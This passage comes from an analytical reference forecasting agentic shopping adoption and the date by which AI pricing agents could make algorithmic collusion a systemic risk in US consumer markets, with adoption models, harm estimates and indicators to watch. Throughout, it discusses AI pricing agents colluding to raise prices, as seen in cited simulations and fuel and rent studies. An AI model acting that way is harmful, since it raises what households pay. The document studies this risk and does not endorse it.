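| Canaves (eMarketer) | Sales that AI platforms or retailers' own assistants directly influence | 15.8% of US online retail sales |
| Bain | Purchases that agents start, influence or complete, excluding those that only use AI for search | 15–25% of US online sales |
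| Morgan Stanley | Spending through "agentic shoppers" | 10% of US online sales, or 20% in an optimistic case |
| Mastercard | Online shoppers who routinely use agents to buy and pay | One in ten |

The forecasts agree more on percentages than on what they count. Bain's forecast starts with purchases that agents start, influence or complete, but concludes that AI will be "completing up to a quarter of transactions" by 2030. A reader who saw only the conclusion would take it for a forecast of orders placed by agents. Global estimates are even vaguer. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *McKinsey reports AI agents could mediate $3T to $5T in global commerce* (2026) relays one from the consultancy McKinsey, and "mediate" could cover almost any involvement.

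Much of eMarketer's total also doesn't involve an independent buying agent. eMarketer's *Retailers' AI Tools Will Account for the Majority of AI-Driven Ecommerce Sales* attributes most AI-driven sales into 2030 to tools such as Walmart's Sparky. That leaves less than 8% of US online sales in 2030 for general platforms such as ChatGPT. eMarketer's *Major AI Platforms Will Drive Nearly 9% of US Ecommerce Sales* gives those platforms a larger share in 2029, so the firm seems to have lowered its forecast for them.

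In November 2026, eMarketer (2026) described a baseline in which people still direct their purchases, because trust and technical standards limit what agents can do alone. Its separate scenario covers agents that handle everything from noticing a need to paying for the product. Lamb, in *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales*, estimates that full adoption of such agents would raise US online sales nearly 12% above the baseline by 2030. This estimate is conditional on adoption and doesn't include the probability of it.

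Adoption forecasts depend on whether they count all AI-driven sales or only orders placed by agents. Agent-placed orders, at 0.05%, are now roughly a sixty-fourth of eMarketer's 3.2% for AI-driven sales, although the first figure covers Stripe's payments and the second covers US retail. If that ratio stayed the same, a forecast of 15.8% for AI-driven sales in 2030 would mean that agents placed only about 0.25% of online orders. If the agents' share instead doubled once a year, it would reach 0.8% by 2030, and if it doubled twice a year, it would reach nearly 13%. All three outcomes are compatible with the 15.8% forecast.

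Forecasting platforms add little. The Metaculus page *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024) lists a related question on whether an AI shopping agent would achieve "significant commercial deployment" by the end of 2026, with a forecast of 95%. But a service with only a few thousand customers might meet that description. An expert panel cited in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* used a more measurable quantity, and expected generative AI to assist with 4% of US work hours in 2025 and 8% in 2027. If agent-placed orders also doubled every two years, they wouldn't reach 5% until about 2040. However, the panel answered before November 2025, and using AI at work is different from letting it spend money.

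### How past forecasts turned out

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, made an unusually checkable prediction in 2025 that within a year a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agentic checkout, and that spending on advertising aimed at AI agents would reach $5 billion. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* specified that only purchases completed by an agent would count, and that the best evidence would be a retailer's own statement, for example in an earnings report. It warned that retailers had a strong incentive to blur the difference between sales an agent completed and sales it only influenced.

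State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) graded the prediction a miss because the evidence did not show that either threshold had been met. The closest evidence it cited was a claim by the founder of Instinct, a shopping agent, of roughly $1 billion in annual transactions. That figure is hard to reconcile with data from Stripe and Forter. It equals about $11 million every four days on average, which is more than half of what Stripe recorded for all agents over the four busiest days of the year. Yet Forter attributes only 6% of agent orders in late November to Instinct. The founder may be counting purchases that people completed themselves, or Instinct may do most of its business outside these two networks.

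Of the report's 69 graded predictions since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. A 48% hit rate is respectable for deliberately bold one-year predictions, but anyone who treated each one as likely would have been wrong about half the time. One of the 2026 edition's new predictions is that Visa or Mastercard will issue a rule on who is liable for agents' purchases. Such a rule could make shoppers more willing to delegate, so it would be a useful early sign of faster growth.

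Whether Visa's forecasts came true depends heavily on their wording. In Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025), a Visa executive predicted that 2026 could be the first season in which agents made a "measurable share" of purchases. Their share was 0.05%, which is measurable, so that prediction came true. Visa also predicted that millions of consumers would complete purchases through agents by the 2026 holidays. Stripe's $20 million implies roughly 92,000 orders over Black Friday weekend, so the second forecast looks far too high unless Stripe handled only a few per cent of all agent orders.

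Forecasts from late 2025 were too optimistic, partly because they didn't anticipate a setback at OpenAI. The company launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, and many forecasters took it as a sign that agent shopping would soon grow quickly. According to the investment firm Activant Capital, OpenAI closed the checkout within six months, citing a lack of flexibility, and went back to sending shoppers to retailers' sites. ChatGPT was placing orders through a commerce protocol again by autumn 2026, but a forecast extrapolated from the first launch would have missed the interruption.

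Forecasts of automated ad buying were too low. In March 2015 eMarketer expected automation to account for 63% of US display spending in 2016. It raised this to 67% in January 2016, and later that year to 73%, as MediaPost reported. The final revision came partly from Facebook's strong earnings. One large platform's growth had raised the figure for the whole market, without thousands of advertisers each having to decide to automate. Forecasts for pricing agents could be too low in the same way if one big marketplace changed its default settings.

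## Estimating when collusion risk becomes systemic

This reference treats collusion risk as systemic when sellers' agents at level 3 or above set the prices for more than half of sales in markets that cover a tenth of a country's consumer spending. Buyers' use of agents does not affect this threshold. The dates in this section are this reference's own estimates for the United States. They combine official spending data with adoption shares that are largely guesses, and readers can substitute their own shares and recalculate the dates.

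### Six markets and their starting points

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026) puts average household spending at $81,905 in 2025. Households spent $6,272 of that on rent, $6,491 on groceries, $2,503 on motor fuel, $1,366 on hotels and other lodging, and $1,199 on public transport, including flights. Clothing, furnishings, household equipment and cleaning supplies together accounted for $5,209. These six markets make up 28% of household spending. The model leaves out the rest, including mortgages, insurance, health care and restaurants, because there is too little evidence on who or what sets the prices.

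Nobody has reliably measured level 3 pricing in these markets, so the starting shares are rough:

- Public transport starts at 60%, because airlines' revenue management software already works roughly at level 3, but the category also includes buses and taxis.
- Hotels start at 20%. They rely heavily on software, but managers often approve each price.
- Fuel starts at 10%, halfway between the 20% of German stations that Clark and Ershov report and almost none in Sweden.
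- Clothing and household goods start at 5%, since most repricers follow fixed rules.
- Rent starts at 3%. Calder-Wang and Kim find that pricing software covers about 10% of rental homes, and the model assumes that three in ten of those landlords let it accept its own recommendations.
- Groceries start at 1%, because there is little sign that supermarkets let software choose their regular prices.

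### From adoption to a date

The model uses an S-curve with a ceiling of 80% in every market, so a fifth of sales never move to agents. The odds of adoption double every two years at the middle growth rate, every year at the fast rate and every four years at the slow rate. The middle figure is about the geometric mean of four doubling times from early growth: automated ad buying (one year), rental software (1.2), the AI share of pricing jobs (3.2) and online shopping (3.8).

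Rent at the end of 2036, under the middle rate, shows how the calculation works:

1. The odds today are 3 ÷ (80 − 3) = 0.039.
2. Ten years bring five doublings, which raise the odds to 1.25.
3. The adoption share is then 80% × 1.25 ÷ 2.25 = 44%.
4. Suppose each local market has four equal sellers that decide independently. Agents price more than half of sales only if at least three sellers adopt, which happens in 4a³ − 3a⁴ of markets, where a is the adoption share. At 44% that is 23% of markets.
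5. Rent is 7.7% of spending, and 23% of 7.7% is 1.8%.

The table repeats this for each market. The last three columns give the spending that counts towards the threshold at the end of 2036, as a percentage of all household spending.

| Market | Share of spending | Level 3 share now | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public transport, including flights | 1.5% | 60% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
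| Hotels and other lodging | 1.7% | 20% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Motor fuel | 3.1% | 10% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.5% |
| Clothing and household goods | 6.4% | 5% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 5.1% |
| Rent | 7.7% | 3% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Groceries | 7.9% | 1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| All six | 28% | 8% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 21.9% |
| Year the total passes 10% | | | 2048 | 2037 | 2032 |

Under the middle rate, agents would set prices for about 13% of household spending in 2036, but only 8.7% would be in markets where they price most sales. Groceries, the largest market, would contribute almost nothing by then. Flights, where software already does the most pricing, are too small a part of household budgets to matter much. Leaving out public transport delays the middle date by about seven months, so it makes little difference whether airlines' older software counts as a pricing agent.

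### Two events, six dates

Each date in the next table is the year by whose end the event has the stated chance of having happened.

| Event | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers' agents alone reach the threshold | 2032 | 2039 | 2065 |
| Agents act on both sides in a tenth of consumer spending | 2034 | 2047 | 2080 |

These dates are judgements informed by the model. The 50% date for sellers is two years later than the model's middle result because online shopping, automated ad buying and rental software all slowed after their early growth. The 90% date is very late because adoption could stall well below 80%, in which case the threshold might never be reached.

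The second event is stricter. A purchase counts only if a buying agent placed the order and a pricing agent set the price, and such purchases must make up a tenth of all consumer spending. The Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026) puts US online retail sales at $340.2 billion for the second quarter. That is about $1.36 trillion a year, or 12% of the $11.3 trillion that American households spend. At today's level of online shopping, agents would have to be on both sides of more than four-fifths of online retail sales.

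Online shopping will probably grow, and people also book travel and other services online. Suppose all online purchases reach 20% of consumer spending, and sellers' agents price 70% of them. For collusion risk to become systemic, buying agents would then have to place 71% of online orders, compared with about 0.05% now. The odds that an agent places a given order would have to double 12.3 times. That would happen in 2039 at one doubling a year, or in 2045 if the second half of the doublings took two years each. The 50% date is later still because many shoppers may never hand over that much of their shopping.

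AI agents still make only a small share of online purchases. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reports that agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday, although most shoppers used AI to help them choose. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agents' spending through Stripe reached 115 times its 1 September level. Even that peak was equivalent to just over $1 billion a year, less than a thousandth of US online retail sales.

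Sellers could reach their threshold much earlier because their software already sets many prices, and a few large companies or vendors can switch thousands of prices to agents at once, while millions of households would have to adopt buying agents. Sellers' agents can also set rents and fuel prices, while shopping agents rarely buy either. The first event also counts a whole market once agents price just over half of its sales, whereas the second counts only individual purchases with agents on both sides.

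Based on the 50% dates, pricing agents would face mostly human shoppers for about eight years, so any help that buying agents might give against collusion would come after the risk had emerged.

### Which inputs move the date most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps everything else at its middle value, which gives 2037.

| Input | Middle value | Change that brings the date forward | Change that delays it |
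|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Odds double every two years | Every year: 2032 | Every four years: 2048 |
| How rivals adopt | At least three of four, independently | One vendor switches all four together: 2034 | All four must adopt: 2046 |
| Ceiling | 80% | 100%: 2036 | 60%: 2041 |
| Starting shares, except public transport | As listed above | Doubled: 2035 | Halved: 2039 |

The estimated date depends most on the growth rate, which is also the input that a few more years of data would improve most. The data on starting shares are poor, but doubling or halving the shares moves the date by only about two years.

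Requiring all four sellers to adopt is stricter than the threshold but closer to the pattern that Assad and colleagues found in small German fuel markets. If that pattern holds elsewhere, widespread harm could come nearly a decade after sellers reach the threshold.

A low ceiling has the largest effect. If agents' share of sales never rises above 50% in any market that starts below that level, the local markets where agents price most sales never add up to a tenth of spending. Removing rent from the model, for example to represent a government ban on rental pricing software, delays the date to 2039.

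The estimate also depends on the definition of consumer spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026) puts tenants' rent at $777 billion in 2025, fairly close to the $866 billion implied by the household survey. But total spending is far larger in the national accounts, partly because they include health care paid for by insurers and governments, and the rental value of homes that people own. *Personal consumption expenditures excluding food and energy* (2026) gives $18.7 trillion even without food and energy, so rent is less than 4.2% of total spending in the national accounts, compared with 7.7% in the household survey. If the total is about $20 trillion, a tenth of it is $2 trillion rather than $1.1 trillion, and the middle date moves to 2042. A forecaster has to choose one of the two measures in advance, since this choice alone shifts the date by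 more than four years.

### From exposure to harm

Reaching the threshold means that a tenth of consumer spending is exposed to pricing agents, but prices may not be any higher. A rough estimate of the harm is

harm = exposure × chance that prices rise × size of the rise

| | Exposure | Chance that prices rise | Size of the rise | Harm, share of all spending | Cost per household per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
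| Low | 10% | 15% | 1% | 0.015% | $12 |
| Middle | 10% | 40% | 3% | 0.12% | $98 |
| High | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.8% | $655 |

There is better evidence for the size of the price rise than for its likelihood. German pump prices rose by about 3% where both stations in a market adopted pricing software. For rents, Calder-Wang and Kim estimate a rise of 1.4%, and the Council of Economic Advisers estimates 4%. The high case uses 10% because language model agents may collude more successfully than older software. That is less than half the rise that Keppo and colleagues found with two patient agents in a simulated market.

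The 40% chance is mostly judgement. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that researchers had reached no overall consensus on algorithmic collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* suggests that prices could fall in some markets, so the low case could be too high.

The middle estimate of $98 per household equals about $14 billion a year nationwide. The Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of rental pricing software alone at $3.8 billion in 2023, so $14 billion is plausible for a wider set of markets. If sellers in different markets use agents built on the same few models, the agents may keep prices high in most of those markets or in hardly any. At a 3% price rise, the cost would then be near $246 per household or near zero. The $98 estimate is the average of those two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, so the actual cost will probably not be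 close to it.

Harm can also spread beyond the exposed sales. When landlords with pricing software raise rents, other landlords nearby face less competition and can raise theirs. The Council left this effect out, which is one reason it calls its $3.8 billion estimate a lower bound.

### Why the dates could be too early

The strongest reason to expect later dates is that businesses adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities improve. Digital Watch reports that only about 37% of US businesses with at least 250 employees used AI for any purpose in the first months of 2026. That figure includes uses such as chatbots, which are a smaller step than letting software choose prices. Among businesses of all sizes, 20–23% expected to use AI within six months, yet actual use stayed roughly flat during the survey period.

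Sellers may also choose not to delegate pricing to an algorithm, or may take back control later. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, participants decided whether to adopt the algorithm. Prices were at first highest in the version where adopters could not override it, but they fell in later games. The researchers warn that studies may overestimate the risk of collusion if they ignore people's choice to adopt. Laboratory participants can go back to setting prices themselves more easily than a supermarket chain can, so the experiment is better evidence about small sellers than about large ones.

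Enthusiasm about AI shopping has exceeded shoppers' actual use of it before. Patrick Collison, who runs Stripe, said the first quarter of 2026 would be remembered as the start of an AI-driven "singularity", but eMarketer's *Stripe releases hundreds of features at Stripe Sessions* notes that shoppers were not behaving that way, citing the withdrawal of ChatGPT's checkout. On the assumptions above, agents would have to place nearly three-quarters of online orders to reach the second event, yet Wahba reports that fewer than a quarter of adults trust AI to handle a purchase.

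### Why they could be too late

An S-curve describes gradual adoption, but one software update could move a large share of a market at once. If a big marketplace switched on a pricing agent by default and the level 3 share of clothing and household goods jumped from 5% to 30%, the middle date would move from 2037 to 2036. Similar jumps in rent and groceries would move the date much earlier, because those markets are bigger and start from lower shares.

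The model may also undercount how much pricing software already controls. Managers reportedly accept most of rental software's recommendations, so many of the rents it recommends are close to level 3 in practice. Starting rent at 10% instead of 3% moves the middle date to 2036. The model also leaves out restaurants and entertainment, which make up another 10% of household spending. If agents spread there as quickly as in clothing and household goods, including them would also move the middle date to 2036. Making both changes would move it earlier still.

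Shopping agents could spread faster than online shopping did because they need less new infrastructure. Stripe says Muse can check out instantly at more than a million businesses that accept Stripe's Link wallet. FinWave Japan reports that 41% of people who bought through agents over the Black Friday weekend were doing so for the first time. Flights, travel and lodging made up more than 40% of agents' spending before the sales, so those markets could have agents both buying and selling years before others do.

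The case for earlier dates is somewhat stronger for sellers, since it depends on decisions by a few companies with a clear financial motive. When both buyer and seller use agents, there is a stronger case for later dates, because no single company can make most households delegate their shopping.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

The next table lists observations that should change the estimates. The shifts are rough judgements based on the sensitivity test. They apply to the 50% dates, except in the last row.

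| Observation | If high | If low |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of Stripe's payments over Black Friday weekend 2028 | Above 0.4%: both-sides date three years earlier | Below 0.1%: four years later |
| AI share of US pricing jobs in 2028 | Above 8%: sellers' date two years earlier | Below 4%: two years later |
| UK firms using pricing algorithms in early 2028 | Above 40%: sellers' date one year earlier | Below 25%: one year later |
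| A competition authority's measurement of level 3 pricing in groceries or household goods | At least double the starting share: sellers' date one to two years earlier | Half or less: one to two years later |
| A large marketplace or rental software vendor turns on level 3 pricing by default | Most clients keep it on: sellers' date one to three years earlier | Most turn it off: one year later |
| A field study of markets where most rivals use separate AI agents | Prices at least 3% higher: chance of a price rise goes from 40% to 60% | No rise: down to 25% |

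The Stripe figure will be the quickest to check. If it doubles each year from 0.05%, it would reach 0.1% in 2027 and 0.2% in 2028. A single holiday season can be misleading, so a forecaster should compare the same weekend each year and find out whether one newly launched product explains most of the growth.

Measuring level 3 pricing directly would be the most valuable, because the current figure is a guess. Clark and Ershov's proposed census of fuel pricing software would do this for one market. If it showed that most neighbouring stations share a vendor, the estimated date for fuel should move earlier, even if the adoption share is no higher than expected.

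If several large states banned rental pricing software outright, that should delay the sellers' date by up to two years. Banning only the use of competitors' private data should barely change it, since landlords could switch to separate agents. If card networks accepted liability for agents' mistakes, the both-sides date should come one or two years earlier.

The CMA says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion, partly with its own AI tools. A confirmed case of collusion between separate agents would raise the estimated chance of a price rise, perhaps to 55%. Two years without a confirmed case should lower the estimate only slightly, to about 35%, because few markets yet have enough pricing agents for such a case to arise.

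Several of these observations would probably occur together, so a forecaster should not add up their shifts. For example, a marketplace that turned on pricing agents by default would also raise the next measurement of level 3 pricing in household goods. A forecaster who saw both should move the sellers' date by about two years, not four or five.
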